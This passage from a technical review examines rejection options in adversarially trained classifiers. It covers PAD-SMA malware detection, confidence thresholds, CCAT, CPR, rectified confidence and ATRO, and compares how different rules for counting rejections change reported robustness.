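On Malscan, where the classes are about equal in size, accuracy goes from 95.54% without rejection to 95.66%, 95.72% and 95.59% at the three rejection rates. F1 goes from 95.75% to 95.89%, 95.83% and 95.47%.

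Most of the rejected apps are again true positives. At @10 the system rejects roughly 390 of them, or 84% of all rejections, compared with 80% on Drebin. But f has about 2,330 true positives on Malscan, so it loses only 17% of them. The system also rejects about 11% of the errors, a smaller share, so F1 drops slightly.

No ranking could have lowered F1 much on Malscan. A tenth of its test set is about 464 apps, and even if every rejected app had been a true positive, F1 would have fallen only to 94.7%. On Drebin, a tenth of the test set is about 957 apps, nearly as many as there are malicious apps in total, and the worst possible F1 is about 50%.

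Class balance may be only part of the explanation. The head's class bias was also weaker on Malscan, where the system rejected about 17% of malicious apps and 3% of benign ones. Li and colleagues trained for 80 passes over the data there instead of 50, and gave the altered apps a tenth of the weight in f's loss. The apps also differ, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested PAD-SMA on Malscan again, this time under the one-sided rule. On unattacked apps, accuracy was 95.62% and F1 was 95.73%. A stricter variant, which labels an app malicious if f labels it benign but g flags it, raised the false-positive rate from 7.86% to 10.43% and lowered F1 to 94.74%. The two false-positive rates imply that g flagged about 2.8% of the benign apps that f had labeled correctly.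 They too write that adversarial training "biases its detector g".

### What would settle the cause

The best evidence that adversarial training caused the preference is the comparison with ICNN, whose head was not trained on altered malware. At @10 on Drebin, ICNN's head removed about 1% of the true positives, while PAD-SMA's head removed 71%. Neither head uses f's internal activations, so the changes to f cannot have altered g's ranking directly. But the comparison covers only one trained system of each kind, and PAD-SMA's joint training changed several things at once.

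Li and colleagues also found that PAD-SMA held up well against most attacks that ignore g, but less well against mimicry, in which malware imitates harmless apps. When attackers had 30 benign apps to imitate, PAD-SMA's accuracy on the malware was 81.27% for Drebin and 65.45% for Malscan. They reason that a head that has learned to separate malicious from benign apps will give low scores to malware that looks benign.

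I would expect—on this reasoning—any head with such a preference to struggle, but so would most systems without one.

The result for ICNN's head was 10.00% on Drebin, where it flagged hardly any malware, and 7.00% on Malscan. Mimicry also fools f directly, so this result is compatible with the explanation but is weak evidence about g on its own.

Two additions to the published results would help a lot. One is the distribution of detector scores on unattacked apps, shown separately for true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Readers could then see how strongly g separates the classes, and whether the malware that f misses tends to score low, as Li and colleagues suppose.

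The other is a PAD-SMA retrained with altered versions of both classes and everything else unchanged, repeated over several random starts. If the preference disappeared, as it does in the two-feature model, the one-sided choice of training examples would be the cause. If it persisted, the most likely causes would be the joint training or the noisy copies. A run on a balanced subset of Drebin, with the original weights, would show how much of the difference from Malscan comes from class balance.

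*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) describes something close to the two-class version for images. The classifier stays fixed and only the detection head is trained. Each training batch contains clean images and an altered version of each one. Both halves therefore have the same mix of classes, so the head cannot use an image's class to tell whether the image was altered. The paper does not report scores by class, so it is still only a prediction that the head does not favor any class.

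### Adversarial training and the classifier's own confidence

Adversarial training does not generally favor one class. Studies of image classifiers usually alter images from every class, and many measure the classifier's own confidence instead of the output of a separate head. Their findings are mixed, but some suggest that adversarial training may help with rejection.

Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, give a reason to expect an improvement. Adversarial training tries to lower the worst loss that any small alteration of an image can produce. Suppose that this worst-case loss averages at most ε, and that the loss is the usual one, −log of the probability given to the true label. If some alteration makes the classifier choose a wrong label with confidence p or more, the true label has a probability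 of at most 1 − p, so the loss is at least −log(1 − p). Only a limited share of images can have a loss that high without pushing the average above ε. By Markov's inequality, that share is at most

ε / (−log(1 − p)).

With ε = 0.5, the bound is 72% for wrong labels with at least 50% confidence, 22% at 90% confidence and 11% at 99%. This kind of training therefore limits confident mistakes more tightly than less confident ones, but only for alterations no larger than those it covers.

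Wu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that an adversarially trained network labelled correctly. They searched for altered versions that the network misclassified as confidently as possible, then rejected predictions below a confidence threshold. The table shows the share of images for which a wrong prediction passes the threshold, and the share of unaltered images that the system accepts.

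| Largest change per pixel | Wrong, no rejection | Wrong, threshold 90% | Wrong, threshold 99% | Clean images accepted at 90% and 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 86.7%, 72.6% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% | 90.0%, 75.4% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% | 90.0%, 76.5% |

For a network with ordinary training, the 90% threshold reduced wrong predictions only from 99.3% to 99.1%, even at the smallest change. Adversarial training made confidence a much better indicator of mistakes, but the benefit shrank as the changes approached the largest size used in training.

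These results are for attacked images. The classifier labeled all 1,000 images correctly before they were altered, so each clean image the threshold rejected meant losing a correct prediction. The experiment therefore cannot show whether rejection would raise accuracy on clean data.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, see a weakness in the standard method. It trains the network to be highly confident in the true label everywhere within a certain distance of each image, and they suspect that this confidence does not carry over sensibly to larger changes or other kinds of attack. Their alternative, CCAT, trains the network to lose confidence as an image moves away from the original, so that a threshold can reject it. For K classes, the target for an altered image is a mixture of the true label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities of 1/K for all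 classes, with weight 1 − λ. The weight is

λ = (1 − d/ε)^ρ,

where d is the size of the change and ε here is the largest change used in training. Beyond ε, λ is zero.

With the illustrative value ρ = 10 and ten classes, a change one eighth of the maximum already lowers the target probability of the true label to about 34%. This probably helps explain Addepalli and colleagues' finding that CCAT rejected most CIFAR-10 images with barely visible noise added. Low confidence in such a system indicates that an image is far from ordinary images, and the classifier may still label it correctly.

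A confidence threshold also rejects correct predictions with low confidence. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that adversarial training mostly corrects confident mistakes and neglects these underconfident predictions. In one of its examples, the model still classifies a slightly altered image correctly, but with only 2.3% confidence.

The most systematic comparison is by Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. They trained image classifiers with six existing adversarial training methods under the same conditions, then evaluated them with the option to reject inputs. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better. Higher accuracy under attack did not reliably come with a lower AUGRC.

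One of their comparisons is between plain adversarial training and IKL-AT, a newer method with a different loss. IKL-AT raised accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, from 68.05% to 69.90%, but AUGRC also rose, from 7.85 to 8.00. Separating the two kinds of images shows where the deterioration occurred. These figures are averages over four ways of varying the training images:

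| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean AUGRC | AUGRC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.5% | 51.6% | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| IKL-AT | 84.0% | 55.8% | 4.2 | 11.8 |

Under attack, IKL-AT did better on both measures. On clean images, its AUGRC was about a third higher, and its half-point loss of accuracy explains only a small part of that increase. The rest must come from a worse ranking, with more of the network's mistakes among its confident predictions. Comparing the two methods only by accuracy under attack would therefore favor IKL-AT, even though its confidence is a less reliable indicator of its mistakes on clean images.

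When Sournac and colleagues allowed a risk of 5% in one set of tests, three strong existing methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images. Their own method, which also trains the network to keep its evidence for each class stable when an image changes, lowered the average AUGRC to 6.52 and raised average accuracy to 71.84%.

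## Counting rejections when inputs are attacked

Rejecting an ordinary input usually withholds a correct prediction, but rejecting a tampered input may be the best available outcome because it prevents the wrong label the attacker wanted. "Accuracy under attack" therefore depends on how the evaluator counts rejected inputs.

In the formulas below, x is a clean input with true label y, and x′ is an altered version of it. The size of the alteration is d(x, x′), and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. S(x) is the output of the whole system, either a label or ⊥ for a rejection.

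### Three counting rules

The most generous rule treats every rejected attack as a success. Sotgiu and colleagues use it to evaluate Deep Neural Rejection, their detector for images. With N test inputs,

clean accuracy = (inputs with S(x) = y) / N

accuracy under attack = (inputs with S(x′) = y or S(x′) = ⊥) / N.

A rejection counts as an error on a clean input and a success on an altered one. Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) use the same scoring for attacked images in *FADER*, which presents a faster version of detectors that reject altered inputs. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, instead report the error rate on altered inputs, meaning the share that the system accepts and mislabels. They argue that a rejected altered input is "properly handled" even if the classifier would have labelled it correctly.

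Under this rule, rejecting a clean image counts as an error, but rejecting the same image counts as a success once an attacker has altered it, even invisibly. Deep Neural Rejection and FADER both use a threshold that rejects 10% of clean images, so accuracy can jump by up to ten points without any change in the system's behaviour. Crecchi and colleagues found that accuracy rose at small alterations for all their detectors. They explain that slightly altered images land far from the training data, where the detectors reject them. A reader can correct for this effect by subtracting the rejection rate from the accuracy under attack, which leaves the share of altered images that the system still labels correctly.

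A stricter measure is the robust error with detection, which Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, credit to Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. It is the share of inputs for which

S(x) ≠ y, or S(x′) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The stricter measure counts rejecting a clean input as an error, so a system that rejects everything has an error of 100%, whereas under the first rule it would be 100% accurate under attack. But the stricter measure still doesn't count rejecting an altered input as an error, however small the alteration.

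Chen and colleagues object that such rejections can be expensive. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in. They therefore let the cost of a rejection depend on the size of the alteration, through a function ℓ(r) that starts at its maximum for clean inputs and never increases with r. The loss on an altered input x′ is

- 1, if the system accepts it and gives a wrong label
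- ℓ(d(x, x′)), if the system rejects it
- 0, if the system labels it correctly.

The total robust loss is the average, over all inputs, of the largest loss the attacker can cause with an alteration of size ε or less. Chen and colleagues use two loss functions for rejecting an altered input. The step loss is 1 for alterations up to a chosen fraction α₀ of ε, and 0 for larger ones. The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, where r is the size of the alteration, and falls gradually from 1 to 0 as r grows to ε. With the step loss and α₀ = 0, the total robust loss equals the robust error with detection.

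### One system scored three ways

Suppose a system behaves as follows on 1,000 images, and the attacker always finds the alteration that most increases the error or loss being measured. The last three columns give each group's contribution to that error or loss, with a ramp cost of t = 1.

| Behaviour of the system | Images | Rejected attacks count as successes | Robust error with detection | Total robust loss |
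|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every version | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right on the clean image, can be made to reject from 0.1ε | 300 | 0 | 0 | 270 |
| Right on the clean image, can be made to reject from 0.8ε | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Right on the clean image, accepts a wrong label for some alteration | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Rejects the clean image, never accepts a wrong label | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
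| Wrong on the clean image | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 200 | 490 |

Accuracy under attack is 85% by the first rule and 80% by the second. The total robust loss is 0.49, mainly because the attacker can trigger a rejection on 300 images by altering them only a tenth as much as permitted. If every rejection counted as an error, only the first group would be correct, and accuracy would be 40%.

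If the system rejects all of the attacker's versions of the second, third and fifth groups, it accepts 550 images and labels 400 of them correctly, for a selective accuracy of 72.7%.

Chen and colleagues recommend plotting a curve instead of choosing one cost function. For each α between 0 and 1, the curve shows the error when rejections count as errors for alterations up to αε but not for larger ones. In this example it starts at 20%, rises to 50% at α = 0.1 and reaches 60% at α = 0.8. The total robust loss for any cost function of this kind is a weighted average of the curve. With t = 1, all values of α have equal weight, so the loss is the curve's average height, 0.49.

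### Rejecting images that have barely changed

CCAT trains a network to lose confidence as an image moves away from the original, and its measured robustness depends heavily on how rejections are counted. Chen and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, altering each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. CCAT rejected 1.82% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50%. But for 99.30% of the test digits, they found an alteration of 0.02 or less that made CCAT reject the image. With a step cost covering the smallest 5% of alterations, its total robust loss rises from 0.245 to 0.994.

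An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working could exploit this. In malware detection, for example, the attacker could flood the analysts with barely altered harmless apps.

Chen and colleagues' method, CPR (consistent prediction-based rejection), adds a check to an existing classifier. CPR labels the input, then runs a short gradient search for a nearby input that gets a different label. If the search finds one, CPR rejects the original input. In effect, it rejects inputs close to the boundary between two classes.

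To see why CPR works, suppose that every clean input is labelled correctly and lies at least 0.75ε from the boundary, and that the system rejects anything within 0.25ε of it. An input altered by up to 0.5ε stays outside the rejection zone, so the system still labels it correctly. A larger alteration, up to ε, may push the input across the boundary, but by no more than 0.25ε, so the system rejects it. The system therefore never accepts a wrong label, and it rejects only inputs altered by more than 0.5ε. Without rejection, an attack could make the same classifier mislabel any clean input within ε of the boundary.

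The table compares CPR with CCAT and a plain confidence threshold. CPR and the plain threshold use the same kind of adversarially trained network. The step cost covers alterations up to 5% of the maximum, and the ramp cost has t = 2.

| Data and largest alteration | Method | Clean inputs rejected | Robust accuracy with detection | Loss, step cost | Loss, ramp cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | Confidence threshold | 1.79% | 0.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
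| MNIST, 0.4 | CCAT | 1.82% | 75.5% | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | CPR | 1.99% | 90.4% | 0.097 | 0.187 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Confidence threshold | 13.00% | 50.0% | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CCAT | 9.12% | 27.7% | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CPR | 9.57% | 56.7% | 0.433 | 0.443 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Confidence threshold | 13.00% | 10.5% | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CCAT | 9.12% | 8.8% | 1.000 | 0.998 |
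| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CPR | 9.57% | 17.1% | 0.829 | 0.836 |

CPR's large lead on MNIST comes from alterations larger than the training maximum of 0.3. For alterations up to 0.3, the confidence threshold has a lower loss under the ramp cost (0.097 against CPR's 0.133), because CPR rejects many heavily altered digits that the confidence-threshold system labels correctly. On CIFAR-10, with alterations of 16/255, even CPR fails on more than four fifths of the images.

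Some of CPR's gains depend on rejections that don't count as errors. On MNIST with alterations up to 0.3, a network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, was 89.3% accurate without rejection. Adding CPR raised robust accuracy with detection to 95.8%. If every rejection counted as an error, accuracy would be at most 0.4%, because the attacker could almost always find an alteration that made the system reject the input.

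Rejection also means that fewer clean images are both accepted and correctly labeled. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network labels 84.8% of clean images correctly. With CPR, it accepts and correctly labels about 80.5%. Selective accuracy on clean images still rises to 89.05%, because it counts only accepted images and so doesn't reflect the four-point loss. Robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 rises from 47.6% to 56.7%.

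### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*Learning to Verify* (2026) describes the usual aim as judging prediction quality together with the share of inputs on which the model decides. Many evaluations of detection heads report neither. Atienza and colleagues presented SPADE, a method based on extreme distances inside the network, at ICLR 2025. They used AUC and FPR95 to measure how well it separated clean images from altered ones. FPR95 is the share of clean images that the system rejects when the threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of the altered ones.

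SPADE had an average AUC of 86.1% on CIFAR-10 and 84.5% on CIFAR-100 against three standard attacks that made very small changes to the images. This was slightly better than the four other scores compared. Its FPR95 was 54.4% on CIFAR-10 and 52.7% on CIFAR-100, so catching 95% of these attacks would mean rejecting more than half of clean images. Atienza and colleagues acknowledge that SPADE tends to be overly cautious. Neither AUC nor FPR95 measures the classifier's accuracy on the images that remain.

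SPADE also comes with a guarantee, which concerns small alterations. Suppose an attacker turns an image of one class into an image that the classifier assigns to another. SPADE accepts it only if its internal features lie within some distance a of a training image of the new class. If training images of the two classes are at least b apart, the alteration must have moved the features by at least b − a. Let K be the most that the features can move per unit of alteration. The alteration must then have a size of at least

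(b − a) / K.

SPADE therefore rejects any successful alteration smaller than this bound, with a probability the designer chooses. Larger alterations may get through, and the bound is close to zero if K is very large.

Detection heads tested only against oblivious attacks have mostly done much worse against adaptive ones. The difference was wide for the image detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025), which looks for inconsistencies between the layers of a network. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 99.99% against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

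Yun and colleagues also report what they call system robust accuracy, which they compute only on images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the label and keeps the detector score at or below the threshold. Rejections of clean images count only toward a separate false-positive rate.

At a false-positive rate of 5% and alterations of up to 8/255, system robust accuracy was 97.6% against an attack that used only the classifier's outputs. Against an adaptive attack, it was between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on how heavily the attack was weighted toward evading the detector. Increasing the false-positive rate to 50% raised this to between 68.5% and 74.8%. The increase is less impressive than it looks because flagging half of all inputs at random would stop about half of the attacks.

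Pairing Yun and colleagues' detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised the figure at a 5% false-positive rate to more than 93%. At a 25% false-positive rate, the same pairing raised the figure for BEYOND, an earlier detector, from 19.5% to 93.2%, close to the 94.0% to 95.4% that Yun and colleagues' detector reached. BEYOND had done much worse than their detector on its own, which suggests that the improvement comes largely from the classifier.

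*Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) separately counts two kinds of success on attacked inputs: those that the model labels correctly and accepts, and those that it labels wrongly and rejects. Unlike the rule for Deep Neural Rejection, this gives no credit for rejecting an altered image that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The sum of the two counts, divided by the number of inputs, equals the classification quality measure for clean data.

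Tramèr proves that anyone with a detector that withstands alterations up to ε could build a classifier that withstands alterations up to ε/2, although the classifier would be too slow to use. We can therefore check whether a detection result is plausible by comparing the classifier it implies with the most robust ones known. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the implied classifier was far more robust than any known at the time, which makes the original claims doubtful.

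### PAD-SMA under attack

Li and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on malicious apps only. Their figures imply that they counted a rejected attack as a success. The ICNN system has the same classifier as the undefended network, which the MaxMA attack fooled on every Drebin app. When MaxMA targeted only ICNN's classifier, the system's accuracy was still 96.64%, and those successes can only have come from its detection head rejecting the attacked apps.

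The next table shows accuracy against adaptive attacks, with the threshold at @5. AT-MaxMA is a classifier with adversarial training but no detection head. PGD-ℓ₁ is a gradient search that tries to change few features. iMaxMA repeats MaxMA five times, and SMA is the stepwise mixture of attacks used to train PAD-SMA. For mimicry attacks, the number is how many benign apps the attacker can imitate.

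| Data | Attack | ICNN | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | PGD-ℓ₁ | 0.1% | 80.9% | 89.7% |
| Drebin | iMaxMA | 0.0% | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| Drebin | SMA | 0.0% | 84.1% | 94.5% |
| Drebin | Mimicry, 1 app | 54.9% | 90.3% | 94.2% |
| Drebin | Mimicry, 30 apps | 10.0% | 70.6% | 74.3% |
| Malscan | PGD-ℓ₁ | 1.2% | 71.7% | 84.9% |
| Malscan | iMaxMA | 0.9% | 47.1% | 83.5% |
| Malscan | SMA | 0.9% | 78.4% | 97.5% |
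| Malscan | Mimicry, 10 apps | 17.1% | 60.7% | 59.9% |
| Malscan | Mimicry, 30 apps | 7.0% | 52.5% | 53.7% |

PAD-SMA is far more robust than ICNN against every attack here. Its lead over AT-MaxMA is large against iMaxMA but small or absent against mimicry with many apps. With 30 apps to imitate, attackers got more than a quarter of the Drebin malware and almost half of the Malscan malware past the system. Mimicry attackers only need to be able to query f and g and don't need to know the network's internals.

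On clean data, PAD-SMA's classifier is 1.55 percentage points less accurate than the undefended one on Drebin and 2.16 points less accurate on Malscan. The loss comes from extra false alarms. On Malscan, the false alarm rate rises from 2.73% to 8.58%. AT-MaxMA has similar losses without a detection head, so adversarial training probably causes most of the loss.

Further training can increase resistance to mimicry, but with a larger drop in performance on clean data. Li and colleagues raised the weight of altered apps in the classifier's loss from 0.1 to 1.0 on Drebin. Accuracy against mimicry with 30 apps rose from 74.27% to 85.27%, but clean F1 fell from 90.43% to 78.06%. Ten extra rounds of training on mimicry examples gave 83.64%, again with lower accuracy on clean data.

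These results concern altered feature lists, and not every altered list corresponds to a working app. Li and colleagues also built real apps from the alterations and tested 100 from Drebin. In an automated test, 80 of the originals worked, and 65 to 68 of the altered versions did, depending on the attack. On the altered apps, PAD-SMA performed about as well as Microsoft's scanner and worse than Avira's and ESET-NOD32's, although the attacks were designed around PAD-SMA's features, not the commercial scanners'.

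### Why a lower clean F1 can be acceptable

F1 on clean data reflects the harm of rejecting clean inputs but doesn't measure how well a threshold stops attacks. ICNN's head changed F1 on clean Drebin data by only 0.13 points at @5, yet it stopped nearly all of the oblivious MaxMA attacks. That benefit disappeared when the attack was adaptive.

PAD-SMA's head tends to give malware high scores, which lowers clean F1 under full rejection but may help against attacks. If an attacker disguises malware so that f labels it benign, a head that still responds to the remaining malware features can flag it. The one-sided rule keeps this benefit without the loss of F1.

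Whether the threshold is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and on the costs of missed attacks and reviews. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, and that the threshold stops 50 attacks that f would have let through but also sends 5,000 clean inputs to analysts. The threshold is worthwhile if a missed attack costs more than about 100 reviews. A bank screening apps for its employees' phones might accept that many reviews per attack stopped, while a free app store with few analysts might not. If adaptive attackers reduce the number of attacks stopped from 50 to 5, the break-even point rises to about 1,000 reviews per attack, while clean accuracy and F1 stay the same.

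## Ways to make rejection follow mistakes

PAD's detection head learns to detect tampering, but its training includes no information about which apps f misclassifies. The most direct fix is to train the score on f's errors.

### Training the score to predict errors

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that adversarially trained networks classify more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. A perfect tampering detector would reject every attacked image, and so would reject more correct predictions than wrong ones.

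Their ideal score is "true confidence", the probability that f gives to the true label. It equals f's ordinary confidence when f is right and is lower when f is wrong. Nobody can compute it in use, because it requires the true label, but it shows how much room for improvement remains. In the table, each threshold rejects at most 5% of correct predictions.

| Network | Images | No rejection | Ordinary confidence | True confidence |
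|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Attacked | 0.22% | 0.18% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Clean | 82.67% | 87.39% | 96.55% |
| Adversarial training | Attacked | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |

With thresholds that used the whole 5% allowance, ordinary confidence removed about 35% of the adversarially trained network's errors on clean images and 18% on attacked ones. True confidence would have removed about 85% of the errors in both cases.

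Pang and colleagues approximate true confidence with what they call rectified confidence:

rectified confidence = ordinary confidence × A(x).

A small extra network reads f's internal features and outputs A(x), a number between 0 and 1. Training on images altered to fool f pushes the product of A(x) and f's confidence in its predicted label towards the true confidence, which is the probability f gives the correct label. The ideal A(x) is therefore 1 when f is right. If f labels a dog "cat" with probability 0.7 and gives "dog" 0.2, the ideal A(x) is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

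Their theorem uses ordinary and rectified confidence together. Suppose that A(x) is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, where ξ is at least 0 and below 1, and that the system first rejects every input whose ordinary confidence p is 1/(2 − ξ) or less. Among the remaining inputs, rectified confidence is above ½ for every correct prediction and below ½ for every wrong one. The proof takes two lines:

- If f is right, A(x) is at least 1 − ξ/2, so rectified confidence is at least p(1 − ξ/2), which is more than ½.
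- If f is wrong, true confidence is at most 1 − p, so rectified confidence is at most 1 − p + pξ/2 = 1 − p(1 − ξ/2), which is less than ½.

With ξ = 0.2, the first threshold is 0.556. The theorem also holds for a version of ξ that measures the error in A(x) as a ratio.

The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption that A(x) is close to its ideal value. An A(x) that close already separates right from wrong predictions fairly well, and the theorem doesn't show that anyone can train one. If A(x) is ½ for every input, the assumption requires ξ = 1, and the first threshold then rejects everything. Nobody knows ξ for a new input, either. Pang and colleagues estimate that reaching ξ = 0.1 is about as hard as a classification problem with 20 classes, and they acknowledge that the guarantee benefits only some inputs, around half of the attacked images in one test.

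They therefore used only rectified confidence in their main experiments. The table gives accuracy at the same 5% allowance, followed by the AUC for separating correct from wrong predictions, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 82.6%, 0.618 | 53.1%, 0.588 |
| Ordinary confidence | 86.5%, 0.857 | 57.3%, 0.768 |
| Rectified confidence | 86.9%, 0.861 | 58.2%, 0.776 |
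| ATRO | 73.4%, 0.669 | 36.0%, 0.654 |

Switching from kernel density to ordinary confidence helped far more than switching from ordinary to rectified confidence. The second gain was small and may come partly from better training of the classifier. In one comparison on clean images, a score that appears to be the ordinary confidence of the network trained with the extra module gave 87.1%, slightly more than rectified confidence.

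Rectified confidence remained effective under adaptive attacks. An attacker who had to both fool f and obtain a high rectified confidence needed alterations about 2.6 times as large as one who only had to fool f. On images with simulated frost, however, an energy-based detector did better, reaching 79.1% compared with 77.0% for rectified confidence.

For malware, most of the examples of errors would have to come from altered apps, because the undefended Drebin classifier makes few mistakes on ordinary ones. If a designer alters only malware, those errors are all malicious apps that f labels benign. A separate head without access to f's label might then learn, once again, to give malware a high score. Rectified confidence is less prone to this problem because its score includes f's own confidence.

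### Training the classifier and the rejector together

Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO* (adversarial training with a rejection option), take Chow's losses, 1 for an accepted mistake and c for a rejection, and apply them to the worst alteration of each training input. The label y is +1 or −1, the sign of f(x) is the predicted label, and the system rejects x when a second function, r(x), is zero or less. Since gradient methods cannot minimise these losses directly, they minimise an upper bound:

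max(1 + (α/2)(r(x) − y f(x)), c(1 − βr(x)), 0),

where α and β are positive constants. The first term is large when r accepts the input but f leans towards the wrong label. The second grows as r falls, which discourages needless rejections. Unlike PAD's g, r therefore learns from f's mistakes, and training alters inputs from both classes.

Kato and colleagues trained on alterations of up to 0.001 on the small two-class dataset "australian" and tested with larger ones. At 0.01, the error was 23.7% for plain adversarial training and 13.1% for ATRO with c = 0.2, which rejected 15.1% of inputs. At 0.1, both had an error of 55.3% and ATRO rejected nothing, so the attack had fooled both the classifier f and the rejector r.

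The rejection rate is also hard to control through c. On unattacked diabetes data, ATRO rejected 74% of inputs at c = 0.2, 50% at c = 0.3 and none at c = 0.4.

They also trained neural networks to pick out aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. For alterations of up to 8/255, the error was 32.7% with a rejector but no adversarial training, and 16.7% with ATRO. Both systems rejected about 4% of images, which is too few to explain a 16-point drop in error, so most of the gain must come from a more robust classifier.

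ATRO did badly in Pang and colleagues' comparison above, with an AUC of 0.669 on clean images. This may be partly because ATRO's theory covers two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. Still, training a rejector on errors evidently doesn't guarantee that it will rank inputs better than the classifier's own confidence does.

A designer can also train the rejector for something other than accuracy. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) train it to keep inputs on which f's stated probabilities are reliable. If a patient has a 30% risk of lung cancer, the label "no cancer" is probably right, but a doctor needs to know the risk. This rejector may keep such a prediction, even though it is wrong three times in ten, as long as f reports the risk accurately. The method reduced calibration error by 18% to 25% compared with simpler rules such as rejecting on low confidence.

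### Adding an error estimate to an outlier score

A score that predicts only errors on ordinary inputs can miss outliers that f labels confidently. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule when both kinds of input arrive. Let c_in be the loss from rejecting an ordinary input and c_out the loss from accepting an outlier. Accepting a mistake on an ordinary input has a loss of 1 − c_in − c_out. The best rule rejects x when

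(1 − c_in − c_out) × e(x) + c_out × p(x | out)/p(x | in) > c_in,

where e(x) is the probability that the likeliest label is wrong, and the fraction compares how common x is among outliers and among ordinary inputs. With c_out = 0 this is Chow's rule, and with c_in + c_out = 1 it is the outlier rule.

Suppose c_in is 0.1 and c_out is 0.2. The system rejects an input with no sign of being an outlier if its error probability is above 14.3%. If the density ratio is 0.3, the limit drops to 5.7%, and if the ratio is above 0.5, the system rejects the input whatever its error probability. The system therefore rejects an input with an error probability of 8% and a ratio of 0.3, although neither value would be enough by itself.

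Rejecting inputs by confidence alone can work badly when some come from a class that was missing in training. Suppose an image has a 10% chance of being a cat, a 2% chance of being a dog and an 88% chance of belonging to a class missing from the training data. For a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, the confidence in "cat" is 10/12, or 83%. For a second image that is certainly one of the two, with a 60% chance of being a cat, the confidence is 60%. A confidence threshold would reject the second image first, even though "cat" is more likely to be correct for it.

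In practice the designer has to estimate both terms. Narasimhan and colleagues tried two outlier scores based on the network's internal features, one that measures the features' overall size and another called a residual score. Half of the test images were outliers, and accepting an outlier counted three times as much as accepting a misclassified image. The table below gives the resulting loss on accepted images, averaged over rejection rates, so lower is better. SIRC is an earlier method that multiplies the two kinds of score instead of adding them, and the table shows the better of its two versions.

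| Ordinary images | Outliers | Confidence | SIRC | Sum, feature size | Sum, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.318 | 0.270 | 0.223 | 0.204 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.350 | 0.325 | 0.241 | 0.461 |
| ImageNet | Celebrity faces | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.337 | 0.145 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.378 |

The sum with the residual score had the lowest loss on five of the eight ImageNet outlier sets. The sum with feature size was worse than plain confidence on all eight. A rule that is optimal for exact probabilities can therefore do worse than plain confidence when one of its inputs is poor.

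Another version learns the density ratio from unlabelled inputs collected during deployment, some of which are outliers. It often performed best when the test outliers were of the same kind as those in training. When they were of a different kind, it often performed worse than the versions trained without outliers. An attacker who changes methods would create the same mismatch.

None of these methods would have raised accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiment on unattacked apps. If there are no adversarial outliers and the error estimate is good, the best weight for the outlier score is zero, because any positive weight uses part of the rejection rate on unusual apps that f labels correctly. The designer of a combined score has to decide how much accuracy on clean apps to give up for better attack detection.

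### A threshold for each class

A designer can also keep the head and change how the system applies its score. In the earlier worked example, suppose that g tends to give malware high scores, as PAD-SMA's does. Every rule below rejects 100 of the 1,000 apps, and the table shows the counts for the apps that remain.

| Rule | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 90 | 10 | 20 | 880 | 97.0% | 85.7% |
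| One threshold for all apps | 27 | 3 | 19 | 851 | 97.6% | 71.1% |
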